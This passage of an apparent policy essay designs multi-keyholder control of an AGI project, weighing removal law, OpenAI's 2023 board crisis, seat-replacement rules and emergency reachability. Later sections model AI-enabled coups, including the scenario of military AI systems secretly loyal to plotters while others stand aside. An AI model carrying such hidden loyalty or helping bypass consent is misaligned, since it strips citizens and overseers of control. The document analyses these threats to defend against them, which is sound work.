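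On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president must be able to remove at will officials who wield executive power. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such removal. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Critics quoted in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) worry about the effect on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors much as an AGI board would approve training runs.

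The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Fifteen days later, a district court kept her in office. Cook denies the allegation, and prosecutors haven't charged her.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, left that order in place 5–4. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president needs a cause to remove a governor and must first give notice and a chance to respond, perhaps only in writing. Courts can review the removal and keep the governor in office while they do. The majority justified the exception by comparing the Federal Reserve to the country's early national banks. It didn't decide whether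 the accusation against Cook was sufficient cause.

The White House tried again in August 2026, giving Cook 21 days to answer (Mena and English, *White House renews its attempt to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). Cook replied that the administration had no legal basis for removing her (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*). In October the White House set up a committee to recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Cook's lawyers called the committee biased (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

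The committee's three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice to lead another agency and his pick for labor secretary. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). A hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

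Cook was still a governor in mid-November, almost 15 months after the first attempt to remove her. Slaughter had the same kind of formal protection, but the Supreme Court let the president keep her out of office while her case continued, and then struck the protection down. For a keyholder, staying in office during the case could matter more than winning it, since the project might make its most important decisions in those months. Even a failed attempt to remove one keyholder can put pressure on the others, who see what a dissenter has to go through.

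### Keyholders inside the executive branch

A board that can forbid training runs, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would almost certainly wield executive power, so a president could dismiss its members for voting no. The Federal Reserve's exception probably wouldn't protect them, because it depends on institutions from the founding era, and an AGI board has no obvious counterpart among them.

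The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give itself the power to remove an official who carries out the laws, except by impeachment. Removal by impeachment takes the votes of 218 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Congress may still be able to make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, which stop a board from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes. If a law required six consents from a board of nine, a president with five loyal members could dismiss the other four but would still be one consent short, and the Senate could refuse to confirm a replacement. Congress would also need to rule out temporary appointments that bypass the Senate, as far as the Constitution allows.

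Removing one member can leave a board unable to act. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with two members, one short of a quorum, so it couldn't decide cases for most of that year, and workers and employers had to wait. If an AGI board lost its quorum, the result would be mostly safe if new training runs couldn't start without its approval, but not if its votes were needed to stop a dangerous run.

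*Slaughter* may threaten the consent rule too. The Supreme Court notes that most state governors in the 1770s and 1780s could act only with a council's consent, and that the Constitution's framers rejected this arrangement for the president. A president who needs six keyholders' consent to use an AI model would be in much the same position as those governors. No court has ruled on such a law, and Congress does control what it funds and authorises, but a designer should expect a challenge.

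The court's main argument is that voters know whom to blame when one president is in charge, whereas members of a council can blame each other. Publishing how each keyholder voted partly solves this, but it also makes the votes easier to buy. Blame is also a weak restraint on a president who could use a superintelligence to avoid the next election.

The safest keyholders would be people no president can dismiss, such as the representatives of allied governments in MacAskill's plan. Each government could still dismiss its own representative, but a leader who wanted six founders' consent would have to persuade several governments to dismiss theirs, rather than dismissing four keyholders directly.

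### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023 that the legal power to dismiss someone isn't always enough to remove them. The company was controlled by a six-member nonprofit board whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, so investors had no vote.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied OpenAI's computing power, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

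On Saturday, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. According to an internal memo to staff, the dismissal wasn't a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. The directors gave no detailed explanation.

On Sunday, Altman returned to the office to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed. Murati had sided with Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Around midnight in California, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group.

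By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too and said he regretted his part.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman formally resumed the job on 29 November. A law firm's review later concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

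The directors had the votes, but Microsoft had the computers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and jobs to offer. The dismissal also put at risk a deal valuing the company at $86 billion, in which many employees expected to sell shares. The board had no successor the staff would accept and had given people little reason to side with it. Someone who thinks the dismissal was a mistake can read the week more favourably, as employees refusing to go along with four people who wouldn't explain themselves.

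Before voting to remove an AGI project's director, keyholders should therefore have a successor who has agreed to serve, reasons they can give the staff at once, and control over who can log in to the machines. A staff walkout would matter less in a project run mostly by AI workers, but a director who kept command of those workers would be even harder to dislodge than Altman was.

Removing a keyholder should be easier than removing a director, since keyholders don't run anything. The project can stop accepting a keyholder's signature within minutes, whatever the staff think. This makes captured keyholders much easier to remove, but it makes honest keyholders much easier to remove too.

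### What happens to a suspended keyholder's seat

Suppose a project requires consent from six of its nine keyholders, and four are loyal to the leader while the other five are independent. The leader accuses three of the independents of leaking secrets and gets them suspended. Whether the leader gains control depends on what happens to those three seats.

| Rule for the three seats | Loyal votes afterwards | Consents needed | Can the leader force a decision? |
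|---|---|---|---|
| They stay empty, and the threshold falls to two thirds of those left | 4 of 6 | 4 | Yes |
| They stay empty, and the threshold stays at six | 4 of 6 | 6 | No, not without both remaining independents |
| The leader appoints replacements | 7 of 9 | 6 | Yes |
| The remaining keyholders elect replacements by majority | 7 of 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Replacements come by lot from a public in which 35% support the leader | 4 to 7 of 9 | 6 | 28% chance |
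| Substitutes named in advance by whoever appointed the suspended keyholders | Usually 4 of 9 | 6 | Less than 1% chance, if each substitute has a 5% chance of being loyal |

Suspending a keyholder should never lower the number of consents needed. In the table's first row, the leader gains control without winning over anyone new. Keeping the threshold at six prevents that, but it also lets any one of the remaining six keyholders block everything.

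Keeping seats empty also weakens the keyholders' power to stop the project. If a long halt requires four keyholders, the five independents could have ordered one before the suspensions, but the remaining two can't. Until substitutes arrive, the project should return to the last state the keyholders approved and start nothing new.

Choosing replacements by lot gives limited protection here, because a leader who fails can try again. If the first draw doesn't produce enough supporters, the leader keeps any it did and suspends three more independents. The leader's chance of gaining control rises from 28% after one round to 68% after two. Lots work better for replacing citizen keyholders, if the draw meets the same quotas and the rules limit how many suspensions anyone can request.

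For appointed keyholders, a fixed list of substitutes is better. Each appointer names them at the start of a term, so a keyholder chosen by the opposition is replaced by another opposition choice. The leader then gains little by suspending dissenters, just as rivals in Peru gained less once substitutes served out the term. But a captor who sees the list can bribe the substitutes first. Naming three for each seat and drawing one by lot when one is needed makes bribery more expensive.

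The person who appoints keyholders should not also be the one who removes them. Long, staggered terms are no protection against a leader who can dismiss and replace six keyholders at will in a day. If a court has to approve each removal, the leader needs evidence that persuades judges. A court friendly to the leader would defeat this rule, so the judges should come from a pool that the leader didn't choose.

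Separating the power to remove keyholders from the power to appoint them isn't enough if the leader still fills the empty seats. An opposition legislature might leave a bribed keyholder in place if the president would appoint the replacement. If replacements came from a list fixed in advance, the legislature could remove the keyholder without letting the president choose the next one.

The project also needs to prepare the technical lock for removals. In Shamir's method, a substitute's share is another point on the same curve, so the project can create spares at the beginning and leave them sealed with a court. Under a 6 of 9 lock, six keyholders must take part in refreshing the shares to disable a suspended keyholder's old one. If a leader suspended four people and the court refused to release the spares, the remaining five couldn't issue new shares to anyone.

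### Hours, weeks and months

Suspension is the only one of the five procedures that could work within hours. Two keyholders or an outside auditor could request it. Three judges would then be drawn from a list of 15, and all three would have to agree to grant it. A leader who had captured three of the 15 would have a 1 in 455 chance of getting all three on the panel. A briefed substitute would take the seat the same day, and the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless a court extended it after a hearing. The rules should allow only one extension, because repeated extensions could amount to removing a keyholder without anyone having to justify it.

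No power decision should take effect while any keyholder is suspended, so that a leader gains nothing by suspending dissenters just before a vote on whom the model obeys. The rules could also allow only one suspension at a time. The leader in the example, who has four loyal keyholders, would then still be one vote short after replacing one independent with a loyalist. But if a foreign government really had threatened several keyholders at once, this limit would leave most of them in place, so the project should freeze expansions until investigators had checked them all.

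Threatened keyholders should also be able to suspend themselves without giving a public reason. Someone whose child has been kidnapped may be unable to refuse the kidnapper, but could hand the seat to a substitute within an hour. The kidnapper would then have to coerce someone else.

Removal by fellow keyholders, the legislature or a court could take a few weeks if the rules set deadlines. Judges acted within 15 days to keep Cook in office, and the 21 days she later had to answer in writing is a reasonable period for a defence. Proving the facts takes longer, as the Latvian case showed. A court could decide within a month whether the evidence justifies keeping someone away from the key, and leave the criminal trial for later. Legislators could also vote within that month, but removal should require a two-thirds majority, because a president's party often holds a simple majority.

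Popular recall takes months even when it goes smoothly. If the transition to AGI lasted 18 months, a recall as fast as California's in 2003 would take up almost half of that time, and one as slow as the campaign against Newsom would outlast the transition. A government could shorten the process by letting legislators call the vote and preparing ballots in advance, but voters would still need time to hear the evidence, some of which would be secret. For a project that makes its main decisions within a year or two, elected representatives are better placed than the public to use recall.

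## Combining the checks and testing the result against capture

No single check stops every route to capture, so a designer has to test the checks together. The design below combines the rules that look best so far. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tried it. In the United States, courts would probably strike down the two keys held by legislators.

### Nine keyholders and their rules

The president picks two of the nine keyholders from the executive and can replace them at any time. Each of the two main parties in the legislature picks one. Senior judges pick one, and a committee split evenly between the parties picks a technical expert. The last three are citizens drawn by lot from a vetted pool: one who supports the governing party, one who supports the opposition and one who supports neither. Citizens serve for six months. The judges' choice and the expert each serve a single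 nine-year term, and their terms end four and a half years apart.

Choosing the expert is difficult. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for the nuclear safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model, but AI has no comparable agreement on who is qualified. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The committee should look for people who have tested models for danger rather than rely on a distinguished record in machine learning.

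| Decision | Consent needed | Role of the legislature | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run or a model | Any one staff member; resuming takes 6 of 9 | None | The stop stands |
| Using a new model | 6 of 9, including two citizens | Both chambers must approve within ten days | Permission lapses |
| Training runs, and wider permissions within limits the legislature has approved | 6 of 9, including two citizens | None | Nothing changes |
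| Power decisions | Four of the six appointed keyholders, and 17 of a new jury of 25 | Both chambers must approve first | Old rules stay |

Within hours of each vote, a few judges and legislators from both parties, all with security clearances, learn how the appointed keyholders voted. Citizens vote in secret. Any one of these judges or legislators can freeze an expansion while the others investigate. Three judges drawn by lot can suspend a keyholder for 14 days, during which a substitute named in advance by the same appointer takes the seat. Permanently removing a keyholder requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

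A two-part decryption key can enforce the rule about citizens. Any six of the nine keyholders' shares recover one part, and any two of the three extra shares held only by the citizens recover the other.

### Packing, buying and collusion

Suppose the leader is the president. In the worst case, every keyholder with a reason to be loyal always votes as the leader wants: both executive keyholders, the governing party's legislator and the citizen who supports that party. The leader then starts with four of the nine keys and has to win over only two more people to reach the threshold of six, as long as one of the two is a citizen.

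| Attempt | Who must still be won over | Rough time | What the captor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing seats | One more citizen, even after filling every seat within reach | Years | Nothing without that citizen |
| Buying or threatening | Two keyholders, including a citizen | Days | Ten days with a new model, unless both chambers approve |
| Collusion by all six appointed keyholders | Two citizens, or 17 jurors and both chambers for a power decision | Weeks | An expansion, but probably not longer terms |
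| An emergency with six hours to act | All three members of a panel | Hours | 72 hours of narrow permission |
| Ignoring the keyholders | Nobody with a key, only the people who run and guard the machines | Hours | Possibly everything |

To pack the group, the leader would have to gain influence over the judges and the committee that picks the expert. The long terms make this slow, because a leader who serves four years will see at most one of those two seats open. Filling both would give the leader six keys, but only one would belong to a citizen, so the leader still couldn't start anything. Creating extra seats wouldn't help either, because that is a power decision.

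Bribing or threatening keyholders is much faster. The leader might offer money to the citizen who supports neither party and frighten the expert. If the leader can find out how people vote, approaching three keyholders may even cost less than approaching two, because no single consent is then decisive. Winning those two votes would unlock a new model for ten days, after which the leader would need majorities in both chambers. The same two votes would give the leader more in a decision on wider permissions, because it doesn't go to the legislature. The design relies instead on one of the cleared judges or legislators noticing something odd and freezing the decision.

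A power decision is much harder to capture. The leader has three of the six appointed keyholders and needs one more, plus 17 members of a jury that the project draws that morning. A leader with 35% support can expect about nine friendly jurors and would have to win over another eight within hours.

If the appointed keyholders collude, they hold six keys but none of the citizens' keys. They need two citizens to agree before they can reserve the strongest model for themselves, and they need a jury and the legislature to extend their own terms. The jury is the more important check in this case because the conspiracy includes the two parties' keyholders, who might win their parties' support in the legislature.

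The tests also reveal a flaw in the design. The leader's four keys are a blocking minority, so the leader can veto every expansion from the first day. Giving one of the executive's two seats to a second person chosen by the judges would leave the leader with three keys. The leader would then have to win over three people instead of two to force a decision, and one person to block a decision. Raising the threshold to 7 of 9 would also require the leader to win over three people to force a decision, but it would make blocking easier for everyone.

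### Reaching enough people in an emergency

In the earlier example of an attack on hospital networks, the project might have six hours to respond. The emergency rule requires agreement from all three keyholders drawn after the request. If each keyholder independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all three will do so is only 51% (0.8³).

Drawing the panel from those who have already answered is quicker, but it lets an attacker influence the draw by cutting people off. If four of the nine are loyal to the leader and the leader cuts off two of the other five, the chance of a fully loyal panel rises from 5% to 11%. If the leader cuts off all five, a loyal panel is certain. The project could wait to draw until seven have answered, which happens within an hour 74% of the time. If the chance of reaching each person rises to 95% after a few hours, seven will answer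 99% of the time, so six hours is probably enough.

Reaching the ordinary threshold of six within an hour is harder. There are 84 ways to choose six people from nine, so the chance of reaching exactly six is 84 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2³, or 17.6%. The chances of reaching exactly seven, eight and nine are 30.2%, 30.2% and 13.4%, so the chance of reaching at least six is 91%. The chance of reaching at least five is 98%.

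These figures assume that keyholders are unreachable for unrelated reasons, such as sleep or a flat battery. This assumption may well fail in an emergency, because the attack that causes the emergency can also take down the phone network. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that an outage cuts everyone off at once.

| Keyholders needed | Reached within an hour, if independent | With a 10% chance of a general outage |
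|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 88% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 82% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 66% |
| 6 of 9, including two citizens | 85% | 76% |
| The same, with a substitute for every seat | 99.5% | 90% |

Requiring two citizens lowers the chance of reaching enough people from 91% to 85%. Substitutes more than make up for this if each is also reachable 80% of the time, but they double the number of people a captor can approach. They help little in a general outage, when the project would need a second means of communication.

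Keyholders also have to agree once the project reaches them. If each one who answers has a 90% chance of consenting, the chance of getting six consents within an hour falls from 91% to 77%. A designer who wants keyholders to feel free to refuse has to accept that some urgent requests will fail.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

Keyholders can also lose the means to consent. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for the study of codes and encryption, held an online election for seven posts. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. The system required all three parts, so that no two trustees could secretly work out the result or read anyone's vote.

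After a month of voting, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his. IACR (2025) called this an honest mistake. Nobody could recover the result, so IACR declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. The trustee resigned, and IACR replaced him and promised a written procedure for looking after the keys and a new threshold of 2 of 3.

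According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers treated collusion as a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key. If all three keys are required, the chance of a lockout is about 6%. If any two are enough, it is about 0.1%, but two dishonest trustees can then read the votes without the third.

IACR could repeat its election in a month, but an AGI project that lost the only usable copy of a model might have to train it again. A director could use that risk as an excuse to keep an unencrypted copy, which would defeat the lock. In the nine-keyholder design, losing two of the citizens' extra shares would lock everyone out of the weights, so a court should hold sealed spares.

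Regular drills would catch many of these problems early. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the exercises for CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence. In those exercises, the State Department tries to deliver simulated warnings in under ten minutes. Keyholders could practise by unlocking a harmless test file every month, which would show who had lost their share or didn't answer the phone.

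### Removing one check at a time

| Check removed | Keyholders the leader must win over to use a new model | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two | Permission lapses after ten days unless both chambers approve |
| Citizens drawn by lot (the president fills their seats) | None | The appointed keyholders can collude without asking anyone else |
| Fixed terms | Two | A captured keyholder can stay for life |
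| Disclosure of votes | Two | Wider permissions last until someone notices |
| Legislative ratification | Two | Permission doesn't lapse |
| Suspension and removal | Two | The leader can use the same two people again and again |

Only sortition changes how many keyholders the leader has to win over. If the citizens' seats disappeared and the rule became four of the remaining six, the leader would need just one more person. Ratification adds a second group that the leader must win over, which is far larger and harder to bribe. The other three checks mostly affect how long a capture lasts. Fixed terms make the least difference if the transition to AGI is quick.

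Removing a check can also help, because some checks weaken others. Six-month terms for citizens limit how long a bribe is useful, but they also require more draws. Suppose one in ten of the people who say they support neither party is secretly loyal to the leader. The chance that at least one of the eight draws in a four-year term picks such a person is 57%, compared with 34% if draws are yearly. The leader would still need one other keyholder, but could wait for a good moment to approach that person.

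Disclosure and removal depend on each other, since nobody can remove a keyholder for a corrupt vote nobody knows about. But the same information helps a briber who has a friend among the cleared legislators. Keeping the citizens' votes secret limits the damage, but also makes it unlikely that a bribed citizen will be punished.

Ratification is weaker if the two legislators who hold keys are also their parties' leaders. A leader who wins over the head of the opposition would gain a key and possibly a hundred or more votes in the legislature. The parties should choose less powerful members as keyholders.

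The rule that freezes power decisions while a keyholder is suspended lets a leader who likes the existing rules delay reform. If the legislature wanted to remove one of the president's two seats, a well-timed accusation against any keyholder could postpone the change. Each suspension can last at most 28 days, including its one extension, but a series of accusations could delay the reform for much longer.

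### When the leader ignores the keyholders

All these rules assume that a keyholder's refusal has some effect. A leader who orders the engineers to start the model doesn't need any keyholder's consent. Stopping that leader requires people and AI systems that refuse illegal orders, courts that act quickly, and control over machines.

Control over machines is the most direct protection. In Forethought's Intelsat plan, only half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so a president who seized every American data centre would still lack the other half. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, proposes that Congress be able to suspend payments for the executive's AI computing. Fisher wants this power to work fast, because a month's delay could allow as much damage to democracy as years of delay would today. But suspending payments works only if the company that owns the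 machines switches them off. It does little against a government that already has the chips in its own buildings. In that case, chips that need signed permits to keep running would be more useful.

Most coups have depended on whether soldiers obeyed. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late in the evening and sent troops to parliament. Enough members got inside to vote 190–0 against martial law, and Yoon backed down before morning. Several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought.

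In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, explains why such refusals can spread. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even a tenth of the army can succeed, because the rest don't know how many others object.

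A keyholder's refusal can be useful even if the leader ignores it. If the keyholder announces it at once, soldiers and engineers learn that the order is illegal and that other people know it too. The project normally publishes results in monthly batches, which would be too slow, so the rules should let any keyholder go public immediately when someone acts without consent. Courts, opposition parties and news organisations should be able to check the keyholder's digital signature. Otherwise, the leader could spread large numbers of fake approvals across the country.

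AI systems may replace many of the soldiers and engineers who could refuse orders. Forethought's coup report recommends training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. For an AGI project, that could include refusing any major order that lacks valid consent from the keyholders. The report also suggests that countries might bar fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. It also recommends off-switches that don't depend on a neural network behaving as its developers expect.

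An AI system that does nothing when it is unsure what the law requires isn't safe enough. Davidson points out that a coup could succeed if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% stood aside during the confusion. A better arrangement might use systems from two companies, with one controlling a robot and the other able to shut it down, so that the plotters would have to corrupt both.

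Someone also has to interpret the law, but a captured court must not be able to use that power to stage a coup. Davidson suggests having AI systems predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, and admits that this is hard to define. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and Davidson worries that AI that follows the law very strictly could prevent illegal changes that later generations would be glad of. A keyholder system would have the same problem if nobody could change its obsolete rules, but the design allows such changes with the consent of a jury and the legislature.

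Courts have usually been too slow to stop a bypass on their own. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months after he declared martial law, while parliament had voted to lift it within hours. Germany's Constitutional Court took five years to rule that the government should have asked parliament about the flights over Turkey. Judges can act faster when someone asks for a temporary order, as Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook did, but they still need other people to carry it out. A court that had its own share of the technical control, such as the power to withhold permits from the project's chips, could enforce at least one kind of order itself.

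### When a leader no longer needs people

Sceptics argue that none of this will matter once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. Laws have constrained leaders because people were willing to act on them. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave up power after people in many parts of society turned against it. The country couldn't function without their cooperation.

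Fisher makes a similar argument about institutions in general. Employees can refuse unethical tasks or report them to the public, and an organisation fails if its workers leave. None of these restraints appears in a constitution, so a government could remove them by automating the work, without breaking any rule. The nine keyholders could still vote against the leader, but the leader could then ignore the result.

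A related objection is that anyone powerful enough to impose these checks on an AGI project is also powerful enough to impose a version without them, and has an obvious reason to prefer that version.

The coup report accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but gives reasons to build them anyway. Some safeguards are hard for one person to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions. Many potential plotters may be opportunists who wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards. And for now, nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even ambitious leaders have a reason to support rules that would stop their rivals.

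The reply about opportunists is the strongest for multi-key control, because the nine-keyholder design makes seizing control considerably harder. The reply about rivals is weaker because it depends on leaders being unsure who will win, and that uncertainty will shrink as one project or government pulls ahead.

The sceptics are probably right that no voting rule would bind a leader whose state has already replaced its soldiers and engineers with AI loyal to that leader. But getting there takes a series of decisions about whom the models obey, what they may do and who can check them, and for most of that time the leader still needs human help. Keyholders therefore matter most before automation is complete, and they should guard decisions about whom the models obey more closely than anything else. Fisher similarly argues that people have to establish which AI systems they can trust while humans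 still build them, because later they may have only untrusted AI to do the auditing.

Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could carry a lower risk of a coup than the present situation, in which little constrains the heads of AI companies. Several regulated projects that check each other would probably be safer still. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but calls the figure "very made up".

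### The five checks against the four routes

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the tests above and on evidence from other institutions, since no AGI project has used any of these checks in full.

| Check | Packing | Buying or threatening | Collusion | Bypass | Typical speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition | Strong if the draw is honest | Strong for a jury drawn late, weak for three citizens in office | Strong, because appointed keyholders must persuade strangers | Weak | Hours for citizens in office, days for a jury | The director may control what citizens learn |
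| Term limits and rotation | Strong with long, staggered terms; short terms help a leader who appoints | Moderate if each case has a new draw | Moderate | None | Years for terms, hours for a new draw | Terms are too slow for a sudden transition |
| Published votes | Weak | Mixed, because a briber can also check the votes | Moderate if outsiders can respond | Weak, unless keyholders can announce a violation at once | Hours for cleared overseers, years for the public | Disclosure can make votes cheaper to buy |
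| Legislative ratification | Strong unless the leader controls both chambers | Strong, because a captor needs hundreds of votes | Moderate, because legislators may share the gains | Weak unless the hardware enforces it | About ten days, often longer | Party loyalty |
| Recall | Moderate if the leader doesn't control replacements | Moderate | Weak if colleagues judge each other, stronger if outsiders do | None | Weeks for legislators, months for voters; courts can suspend within hours | A leader can use it against honest keyholders |
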